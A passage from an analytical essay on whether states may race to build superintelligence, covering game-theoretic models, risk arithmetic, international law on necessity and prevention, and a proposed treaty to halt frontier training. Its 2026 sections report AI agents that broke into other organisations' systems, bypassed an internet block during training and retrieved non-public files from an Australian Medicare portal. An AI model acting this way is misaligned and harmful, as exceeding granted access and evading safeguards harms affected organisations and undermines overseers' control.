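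A defender of racing could make the weaker claim that the United States should stay somewhat ahead without seeking a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman do not object to that, since a country can keep a general lead in technology without trying to build superintelligence first. But a modest lead is less valuable than a decisive advantage, so it justifies less risk.

The defender could also deny that the rival is rational. Katzke and Futerman assume that each state understands the dangers and wants above all to survive. Their argument would not cover a leader who did not believe in the dangers or who enjoyed taking risks. This is a real gap in the argument, but a government that relies on it needs evidence about the particular rival it faces, beyond the general point that some dictators are reckless.

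Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead would last long enough to improve safety much. They put AI companies' security at about level two or three on a common five-level scale, where level five means keeping out the most capable governments. A rival that could not steal a model might still train its own on the model's answers.

Even if safety research needs better models, racing leaves less time to study each one. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers get capable systems sooner but have half as long with each generation, so they will have learned less at every level of capability. A safety test is also useful only if the developer is prepared to stop when a model fails it, which is what a racing developer finds hardest. Some of the dangers are not technical, and progress in computer science would not by itself stop the loser of a race from starting a war.

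### What sort of game is it?

Many people who think a race is inevitable are thinking of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. If AI is like this, both states will race even though both would prefer that neither did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs as their argument proceeds. The table shows one state's payoffs at each stage, and higher numbers are better for that state.

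| | Neither races | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, while in the last row it does better by racing only if its rival races. Game theorists call the second case a trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag together, for example, but each will settle for a hare if he expects the other to leave. Katzke and Futerman also conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. This changes what the state should try to do, because it needs only enough confidence that its rival will hold back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would have reason to cheat even a rival it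 trusted completely.

How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on the payoffs. With those in the last row, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in three. Katzke and Futerman assign 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a mutual race and 0 to being left behind, which lowers the threshold to one in nine. Nobody measured these payoffs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into them beyond their order. Still, the payoffs support Katzke and Futerman's point that inspections would not have to be perfect to make restraint sensible.

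In the last column, racing alongside the rival scores higher at every stage than being left behind, which is a problem for critics of racing. A state that was certain its rival would race should apparently race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case. They note that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which could reverse even this comparison, and they deny that any state is certain to race whatever others do.

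### When a pause is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a paper by philosophers and AI policy researchers that has not yet been peer reviewed, examines when a selfish state would pause. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing is worth less, down to nothing if the winner takes everything. A winner that paused first poses no risk, but one that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which lowers both states' payoffs by *C*. Pausing makes a state less likely to win against a rival that races.

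The result depends mainly on *C*, which is how bad the catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win. Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. By the paper's formulas, both states should race if *C* is below about 1.6 and pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those figures they are in a trust dilemma, where each should pause only if it expects the other to pause.

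If the states are twice as uncertain about what it takes to build the technology, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins, so the states have less reason to do it.

Whether a government pauses depends on how bad it believes a catastrophe would be. Extinction seems much more than nine times as bad as victory is good, but a president who imagines the catastrophe as something like a bad industrial accident may put *C* well below the threshold.

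Roussel and colleagues also describe a case that should worry supporters of restraint. A leading state may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the state behind sees its chance and speeds up. A leading state that slows down therefore has to watch its rival.

The model is simple. It ends when one state succeeds, although the loser might go on to build its own system, and it assumes that a pause removes all danger. The 15 per cent is the researchers' own estimate, based loosely on surveys. They also don't consider that a state claiming responsibility for the world has to count everyone else's losses as well as its own. This makes its *C* much larger than a selfish state's, so if it takes that responsibility seriously, it should be more willing to pause.

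Roussel and colleagues think governments have begun to take the danger more seriously, citing polls, open letters and Britain's 2023 summit. American policy has not moved steadily in that direction. The historian Niall Ferguson notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) that the United States has renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He puts its budget at ten million dollars, less than a top company may pay one senior researcher.

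### An illustration with three numbers

A small calculation with invented figures can express the main disagreement. Suppose a state is deciding whether to race. If it abstains, its rival builds superintelligence anyway with probability *q*, and the rival's system would then cause a global catastrophe with probability *b*. If the state races, the total probability of catastrophe is *r*, whoever wins.

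Abstaining therefore carries a risk of *q* × *b*. On catastrophe risk alone, racing is safer only if *r* is less than that.

Let *b* be 10 per cent and *r* be 8 per cent, so that the state is more careful than its rival. If *q* is 0.5, abstaining carries a 5 per cent risk, and racing is worse. If *q* is 0.9, abstaining carries a 9 per cent risk, and racing is slightly better. The two risks are equal when *q* is 0.8. So a government that wants to justify racing has to show both that its rival is more reckless and that the rival is very likely to go ahead.

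The calculation so far leaves out domination by the rival, which is what many racers fear most. If a catastrophe counts as 100 points of harm and domination as 20, a state that abstains when *q* is 0.5 faces 5 points of expected harm from catastrophe. It also faces 9 points from the 45 per cent chance that the rival builds the system safely and dominates, for a total of 14. If racing guaranteed victory, the expected harm would be only the 8 points from catastrophe. Even a fairly small fear of domination can therefore make racing the better choice.

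But a state that races can still lose. If the rival wins 40 per cent of the time, the state that races still has about a 37 per cent chance of being dominated. That adds 7.4 points, for a total of 15.4, so abstaining is again the better choice.

A woman in Peru would also have to count the harm to her from an American victory. If she thought American domination would be half as bad for her as Chinese domination, that harm would be 10 points, which would raise the expected harm of the race by about 5.5 points. She would then be choosing between expected harms of 14 points and nearly 21. An American official who leaves this out is calculating what is good for Americans, which may be reasonable but doesn't look after Peru.

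Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows how far the two points of view can differ. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence would carry a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that if it abstains there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. It regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control, so it builds. If the Chinese system would also carry a 10 per cent risk of losing control, then for someone who cares only about surviving, abstaining carries a 2 per cent risk and the American project a 10 per cent risk.

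The state can also lower *b*. Rendall and colleagues point out that no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If sharing safety methods cut *b* from 10 to 5 per cent, racing, with its 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, would be more dangerous than not racing, even if the rival were certain to build. Some methods might also help the rival build its system sooner, so the state would have to choose carefully what to share.

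### Is the rival racing?

Nobody knows *q*, but there is some evidence about it. Rendall and colleagues see no obvious public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They add that neither China nor the United States has the secrecy and strict controls on technology that went with the nuclear arms race. The US government has allowed the American chip designer Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China on certain conditions, which would be surprising in a race for survival. Rendall and colleagues also note that much of the talk of a race comes from technology companies that would profit from one. In earlier arms races, too, groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated the foreign threat.

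As evidence on the other side, Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used this plan to argue that a moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The plan is Alibaba's, not the Chinese government's, but the government could take it over. China could also have a secret programme, although the buildings and power supply would be hard to hide.

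Ferguson believes that two "barely controlled" races are already under way, one between companies and one between the superpowers. This is compatible with what Rendall and colleagues say, since two countries can compete hard over AI without both trying to be first to superintelligence. Someone can also believe in the race without wanting to win it whatever the risk. Ferguson, for example, compares the situation with the years before the Cuban missile crisis and wants the United States and China to agree on AI arms control.

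The evidence does not support a *q* of 0.9, but it is too thin to rule one out. *q* depends partly on what the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing may be a "self-fulfilling prophecy". If the United States announces that the winner will dominate the world and that it intends to win, Chinese leaders have a new reason to race and may decide that proposing limits is pointless.

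Suppose an American official correctly estimates a 90 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence while the United States is racing. Using that figure for *q*, the official calculates a 9 per cent risk from stopping and an 8 per cent risk from racing, and decides to carry on. But *q* should be the chance that China will build it if the United States stops. If that chance is only 50 per cent, stopping would lower the risk to 5 per cent.

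A rival that has been losing may instead see an American pause as an opportunity, as in the case Roussel and colleagues describe. A state can guard against this by pausing on condition that the rival also pauses, and resuming if it does not.

### Necessity of one's own making

Article 25 of the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, sets out when a state that has broken an international obligation may plead necessity. It includes a rule for states that helped to cause the emergency they cite.

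A state can plead necessity only if its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must not have seriously damaged an essential interest of the states to which the state owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. A state also cannot plead necessity if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity". The commission explained that the contribution has to be substantial, since almost every state plays some small part in its own troubles.

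The International Court of Justice had already applied the same ideas in 1997, in a case about dams on the Danube. Hungary had agreed to build the dams with Czechoslovakia but abandoned its share of the work, saying the dams threatened its environment and drinking water. The court was not convinced that the peril was imminent or that Hungary had no other way to deal with it. It added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity in any case, because it had helped bring the situation about. Hungary had agreed to speed up the work only a few months before suspending it.

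Article 25 may never decide a case about AI, because it is not clear which obligation a state would break by racing. It is still useful as a careful account of when necessity excuses a dangerous act, and a race to superintelligence does badly on each of its conditions. Racing is hardly the only way to deal with a rival if the state has not tried negotiating. The peril may be real, but it is not imminent if the rival has not obviously begun to race. A 1 per cent risk of extinction clearly damages an interest of the international community. A state that provoked its rival into racing has also contributed substantially to the emergency.

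Deterrence is another possible alternative to racing. Some American writers have proposed that each superpower threaten to sabotage any attempt by the other to build superintelligence, first by secret means or cyberattacks and with missiles only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could slow development for a while, but they are unsure whether it would be worth the danger of war. A state that says it has no alternative to racing would at least have to explain why deterrence would be worse.

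The obvious objection to the rule about self-created emergencies is that following it can harm people who did not cause the emergency. Suppose a careless camper starts a forest fire that is moving towards a village, and he can save the village by burning a strip of empty land. He should burn it, even though the fire was his fault. Similarly, if China really were about to build a disastrous system, people in Kenya would need protection from it even if the Americans had provoked China into building it.

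This is right, but it doesn't help the racing state very much. The camper is no longer causing the emergency. His case for burning the strip would be much weaker if he were still throwing lit matches into the grass. A state that keeps racing, keeps telling its rival that the loser will be at the winner's mercy and keeps refusing to discuss limits is still adding to the danger it uses to excuse its racing, and its first duty is to stop adding to it.

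The philosopher Stephen Gardiner made a related objection to some arguments for geoengineering in *Is 'Arming the Future' with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010). Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Its supporters admitted that cutting emissions would be much better. But they argued that governments had made little progress and would probably go on failing, so people might one day have to choose between geoengineering and a climate catastrophe. They concluded that geoengineering would then be the lesser evil, and that scientists should start preparing for it now.

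Gardiner replied that this argument treats the failure to cut emissions as a fact of nature, when the people making the argument, or their governments, are still choosing it. He thought that people who create a choice between two evils may owe its victims more than people who merely face one. For instance, they might have to compensate the victims as well as pick the less harmful option. He also worried that the argument is very convenient for people who would rather not change how they live.

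Superpowers that say cooperation has failed are often among the parties that have to cooperate. If a government has not proposed any limits, it has a weak argument when it says it must race because nobody will agree to them.

The comparison is limited because a rich country does some good by cutting its emissions even if others do not, whereas one state cannot remove the danger from superintelligence if its rival carries on. So a government that had made a serious offer and been refused could fairly say that the failure was not its own, and it would have a much better claim to be choosing the lesser evil.

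### The pauses and refusals of 2026

Two AI developers paused some of their training in 2026, which offers some evidence on whether restraint was possible. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

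In September an OpenAI agent got around a block on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without ruining itself, even when some competitors continue, but not that it could stop for years. Each company was also dealing with a failure of its own systems, which it had reasons to fix whatever its rivals did. None of the pauses tested how the Chinese government would respond to an American offer.

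Dario Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he asked for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

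That is what we would hope to see in a trust dilemma, where one side's restraint makes it safer for the other to follow. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow. In February Anthropic had itself dropped a promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company had evidently concluded that pausing while others continued might achieve little, and defenders of a race make the same argument about states.

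The American government was less willing than the companies. Ferguson reports that in May Donald Trump put off signing an order that would have let developers submit new models for a voluntary government review, because he thought it might get in the way of America's lead over China. In June he signed a weaker version. After Amodei's essay he said that the United States would not slow down, and at the end of September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

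Trump's refusals show that he did not want restraint, but they are poor evidence that it was impossible. The heads of two leading American companies had just said they would welcome a slower pace, so he could have offered China a joint slowdown with their support. He also had a way to make the offer, because on 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

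Nobody knows whether China would have accepted an offer, just as nobody knows whether Stalin's successors would have agreed to an early ban on hydrogen bomb tests. China might have refused, or agreed and then cheated. Either response would make *q* look much higher and strengthen the case for racing. But the United States would lose very little by making an offer, since it could keep working while it waited for the answer. Until it makes one, it cannot truthfully tell people in other countries that it has to race.

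## What responsibility requires before a new danger is created

If a rival refuses a government's offer of a joint halt, the government must still decide whether to build superintelligence. Some people would say its responsibility for international order should keep it from doing so even then. Others would say this responsibility might permit it to go ahead if it met strict conditions.

### Why responsibility might call for restraint

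Bull valued order among states only as a means to order in human society as a whole. If he was right, a government that risks killing everyone to protect international order endangers the people who make that order worth protecting. Museums install sprinklers that might spoil a few paintings, because a fire could destroy the whole collection, but no museum would risk the whole collection to stop a thief from taking part of it.

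This argument allows some risks. A doctor who vaccinates a child exposes her to a small danger for her own sake. But a government that creates a danger mainly to protect its own rank can't claim to be acting for the sake of the people it endangers.

Another argument compares a great power to a trustee, who looks after property for somebody else. The law expects more care from a trustee than from an owner, who may put his own savings into a doubtful gold mine. In an 1886 English case about trustees who had made a loan secured on a brickfield, Lord Justice Lindley said that a trustee must invest as a prudent person would for people he felt morally bound to provide for.

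An older case, *Keech v Sandford* (1726), comes closer to the AI race. A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court made him give it up, though it admitted that this might seem hard, since he was the only person who could not have the lease. It feared that trustees who could profit from a landlord's refusal would not try very hard to change the landlord's mind. Similarly, a state that expects to win a race has a reason not to try very hard to prevent one. If that state is a trustee, it may be forbidden to do what a state without that role could do.

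Peru never appointed the United States or China as its trustee. The closest thing to an appointment is Article 24 of the UN Charter, in which the members agree that the Security Council acts "on their behalf" in keeping the peace. That mandate belongs to the Council as a whole, so no permanent member can use it alone. A government that denies being a trustee on these grounds may owe Peru less care, but it also gives up the authority it hoped to get from its responsibility, including any claim to manage Peru's affairs.

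The last argument for restraint is that a state with more power to do harm needs better evidence before it acts. Suppose a new system has a chance *p* of being disastrous and is otherwise safe. Using it brings 1 unit of benefit if it is safe and does *L* units of harm if it is disastrous. On average, using it does more good than harm only if 1 − *p* is greater than *p* × *L*, so *p* must be below 1/(1 + *L*). The chance of disaster must therefore be below 10 per cent if the harm is nine times as large as the benefit, and below 0.01 per cent if it is 9,999 times as large.

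This calculation only compares totals, so people's rights could justify a stricter limit. It also doesn't settle who must produce the evidence. The developer and its government are the obvious candidates because they have the test results and the money, which a ministry in Lima or Nairobi lacks. It would be unreasonable to demand proof that nothing can go wrong, since no engineer could offer that for a bridge. Drug companies and nuclear operators don't offer it either, but they must present their evidence before they start.

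### When a new risk might be justified

A rule against ever creating a new danger would be too strict. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid on course for Indonesia, and only one country has a rocket that could push it away. If the push only partly worked, the asteroid might hit India instead. The launch would create a new danger for Indians, but a decision not to launch would be hard to justify to Indonesians. Most people would probably want the country to consult India, plan for a wide miss, and launch.

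The conditional view treats a dangerous AI project in the same way. Few writers set out its conditions together, so this list is a reconstruction from the law and ethics of risk:

1. Necessity: no safer method would achieve the same end.
2. Lower total risk: the people exposed would be in less danger than under the best alternative, including waiting.
3. Fair distribution: nobody bears a serious danger without a fair share of the benefit.
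4. Justification: before it acts, the state gives the people exposed reasons they could accept and evidence they can check.
5. A rule for stopping: the state says in advance what would make it stop, and somebody else can tell when that has happened.

The asteroid mission could meet all five requirements, but a superintelligence project would have trouble meeting the first four, for reasons given in earlier sections. Justifying a project is less demanding than obtaining consent for it, because one unconvinced government could not block the project, but it requires much more than an announcement.

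A promise to stop "if the system proves unsafe" would not meet the fifth condition, because the state would decide for itself whether the system was unsafe. A better rule would specify an event that stops the work, such as a system breaking out of its test environment or outside testers finding that they can no longer tell whether it is hiding an ability. It would also specify who may allow the work to restart.

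The rule should also cover the reason for the project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and he left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious prospect of building one. The project had no rule requiring anyone else to consider leaving. A government that races because of a rival should say what it will do if the rival drops out.

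Someone who favours restraint could accept all five conditions and still disagree about what a government should do when evidence is missing. A lenient version of the conditional view allows the government to proceed on its own best estimates, while the restraint view requires it to wait. For a risk of extinction, waiting is usually the better default, because a government in a race has strong reasons to choose estimates that favour going ahead, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Being a great power does not help a state meet any of the conditions, and any country with the rocket could have launched it.

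### What the law of prevention requires

In 2001 the International Law Commission, which also wrote the rules on necessity, adopted separate articles on preventing harm across borders. They apply to lawful but hazardous activities, such as running a chemical plant near a border. They cover activities with a low probability of disaster as well as those with a high probability of lesser harm.

The articles require a state to make the activity on its territory subject to prior authorisation. The state must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. If the assessment shows a risk, it must notify the states likely to be affected, send them the technical information, and wait up to six months for their answer before it decides. If any of them asks for consultations, the states must look for a solution they can all accept.

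If the consultations fail, the state may still authorise the activity, but it must take the other states' interests into account. The articles also list what the states should weigh, including whether the activity could take place elsewhere or in another way. A state may withhold information vital to its national security, as a government building superintelligence would certainly want to do, but it must still share as much as it can. In an emergency, it must warn the others without delay and by the quickest means it has.

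These rules fit AI imperfectly, because they cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". Harm from an engineered virus or from a power station that failed after an AI attack might qualify, but harm from a stolen file probably would not. The UN General Assembly commended the articles to governments in 2007, but states have not turned them into a treaty.

Customary international law requires states to take some precautions before they risk harming another country's environment. In 2010, in a dispute about a pulp mill on the river between Uruguay and Argentina, the International Court of Justice held that a state must assess an industrial project that may do significant environmental harm across a border. In 2015 it added that if the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the country that could be affected.

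The court went further in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, holding unanimously that states have a customary duty to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system. A state that has done everything it reasonably could has not broken this duty, even if harm follows. The court called the standard "stringent" because the threat is so serious, and it expected more from states with greater means. It also said a state can break the duty by failing to regulate private companies.

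All of this would help someone arguing for duties about AI, since private companies in a few rich or powerful countries build the most capable systems. But advisory opinions do not bind states, and this one was about greenhouse gases. Extending it to superintelligence requires an analogy that a court might not accept.

### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious and irreversible harm. They consider this a general principle of international law, no longer confined to the environment. They also rely on the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain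 from killing them. If the duty to protect people covers uncertain threats, states must act on the threat from AI before anyone can prove how large it is.

Druzin and colleagues concede that most of the experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely, and that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. The second concession matters more, because the United States has long denied that precaution is a rule of customary law. In the climate opinion, the court used precaution to help determine how careful a state must be, a smaller role than Druzin and colleagues need it to have.

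The right to life has a firmer basis, but the main treaty that protects it is weakest on the point most important to this argument, the duties that China and the United States owe to people abroad. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but denies that the treaty gives it duties to people abroad. The committee that monitors the treaty said in 2018 that states do have duties to people abroad whose lives their activities affect directly and foreseeably. That reading would protect Kenyans and Peruvians, but the committee's comments are not binding.

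| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| A state must take care that activities under its control do not cause significant environmental harm abroad | Settled |
| It must assess serious environmental risks across borders, and notify and consult if the assessment confirms them | Settled in outline, though states dispute the details |
| It must follow the whole procedure of the 2001 articles, including the wait of up to six months | Not binding as such |
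| Precaution is a general principle that covers every kind of catastrophe | Disputed |
| A state must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction | Advocacy; no international court has ruled on it |

Even if Druzin and colleagues are entirely right, a duty to regulate is weaker than a duty not to build, because a government could fulfil the duty to regulate by licensing a superintelligence project under strict rules.

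### Could precaution favour speed?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle often gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. A ban on a new drug protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. Similarly, delaying superintelligence might delay cures.

This objection is stronger than supporters of restraint usually admit. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent a third of those deaths. A year's delay would then mean 20 million more deaths, while a 1 per cent risk of extinction amounts to about 82 million expected deaths. To save lives on balance, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by more than about 2.4 points, which is impossible if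 the risk is only 1 per cent. If the risk were 10 per cent and ten years of work would halve it, waiting would prevent about twice as many deaths as it allowed.

The calculation favours speed by treating the cures as certain, although they are at least as speculative as the danger, and by leaving out the cures that safer and narrower AI might provide in the meantime. It also counts an old person's death from heart disease the same as a child's death in a catastrophe, and gives no weight to the people who would never be born. Still, it shows that a supporter of delay has to say how long the delay should last and how much safety it would add.

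Precaution can be defended against the objection if it means paying special attention to mistakes that nobody can undo. A government can end a delay, while it may be unable to recall a superintelligence. But delay is just as irreversible for people who die waiting. Precaution is therefore a good reason to wait when the evidence is changing quickly, but a poor reason to wait indefinitely.

### Does restraint bind only the scrupulous?

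Another objection is that only careful governments will hold back, leaving the most dangerous technology in the worst hands. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a halt but largely agree. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer might need only a couple of years to catch up.

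If other states are careless, a careful state should put most of its effort into rules that bind them too. Their carelessness does not justify behaving as they do, because every government in a race can regard itself as the careful one, and the same argument would justify all of them in racing.

Much of what responsibility requires would also take very little time. A state can name an official for foreign governments to call, and tell those governments what its assessments found, without losing a race. The objection that caution loses the race is strongest against a long halt by one country. If a reckless rival were about to finish, and nothing safer could stop it, the conditional view might allow the careful state to build its system, provided that the system made other people safer.

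### The break-in at the Medicare portal

An incident in 2026 was a small test of the habit of warning other countries. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal evaluation, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files.

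OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it. It emailed an address where the public reports security flaws. Staff noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after it arrived.

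Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" and called the manner of the notification unacceptable. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the government's time. But the company could have warned the government that it was investigating a possible break-in and sent the details later.

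The portal held only aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, describing the impact as "relatively minor". The 2001 articles would probably not cover the incident, because the harm was neither physical nor significant. Their emergency rule is still a useful comparison, because it requires a warning without delay and by the quickest means. An email to a public inbox after 29 days would meet neither requirement.

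The Australian government could not have objected to the test beforehand because nobody there knew about it. That government was slow too, which suggests that a duty to notify is of little use unless someone has agreed in advance who will receive the warning. An American government that wanted to act responsibly could require its companies to report such breaches within a few days to a named contact in the country concerned.

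Australia set up a taskforce to examine whether anyone had committed a crime and whether its laws were adequate, and the government may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Enforcing those laws would be quicker than waiting for a new one, but a prosecutor might struggle to show that any person at OpenAI intended the break-in. A law that made companies liable for failing to supervise their agents would be easier to apply.

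### The White House accord

Five days after Albanese announced the breach, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control. The companies promise to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent board committee enforce repairs. The monitoring is partly meant to stop models from getting into other people's computer systems.

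If the controls work, they will protect Australians as well as Americans. But the accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers requires government approval for a dangerous project or involves telling another country about one. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient unless they must publish their findings or face penalties for missing something.

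The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After officials met with them on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates make these voluntary promises easier to check, but the accord still lacks a clear rule for stopping if an auditor finds that a model is unsafe.

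Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report in early 2027 on the technology's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes its stated purpose as ensuring that the United States "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The force may study the danger to other countries, but it was not set up to represent them.

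### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The incident channel and the dialogue that the United States and China agreed on in September come closer to meeting the duties to notify and consult. Before the next round of talks, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that he also said the two nations had to reconcile competition "with the responsibilities of leadership". American officials rarely use such language about AI, and Bessent used it to support managing risks together.

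A hotline could be very useful in an emergency. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power grid as one broke into the Medicare portal, Beijing might think it was under attack. But the hotline's value would depend on what counts as an "incident" and who answers, as an investor quoted by The Straits Times pointed out, and an 83-day wait would make it worthless.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks mentioned this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the official Chinese account, which was more general, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*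 (2026) reported.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. Trump and Xi's new understanding on military AI covers more decisions but is much harder to enforce. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

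The dialogue also does not limit the building of more capable systems. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The dialogue has only two members, whereas the 2001 articles would require a state to notify every country likely to be affected, which for superintelligence means all countries.

### A treaty to postpone superintelligence

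Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe in detail what more active responsibility would look like. They think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would let people keep using today's AI but stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely, which might take decades.

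The treaty would limit how much computation developers may use to train a new model. Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations would be illegal. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training that used between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and smaller training runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations to train.

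To enforce the limits, the coalition would find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take roughly two to four years to reach the upper limit, but only a week or two to reach the lower one. The rule would therefore prevent secret projects at the frontier but not small ones.

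Better methods can make a model more capable without more computation, so the treaty would also restrict some research. This may be its most troubling feature, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge which ideas are dangerous. Scher and colleagues also admit that the treaty would give up some of AI's benefits and America's lead, might expose secrets to inspectors, and would create some opportunities for authoritarian government. They think an AI race would be worse on balance.

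The treaty answers the objection about scrupulous states better than a pause by one country does, because it allows for sanctions and, if necessary, for disrupting a project that breaks the rules. But an attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centre might start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to prevent, so the coalition would need a rule for when not to enforce the treaty.

It would also give a great deal of power to the United States and China, which would be the first members of the executive council, though others could join later. Scher and colleagues defend this on the grounds that it reflects where AI is developed and would keep decisions quick. Kenya and Peru might gladly accept the halt, since it would protect them from a risk they never chose. But they would also give up research and computing power, and they would have a fair claim to seats on the council, or at least a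 say in when the halt ends.

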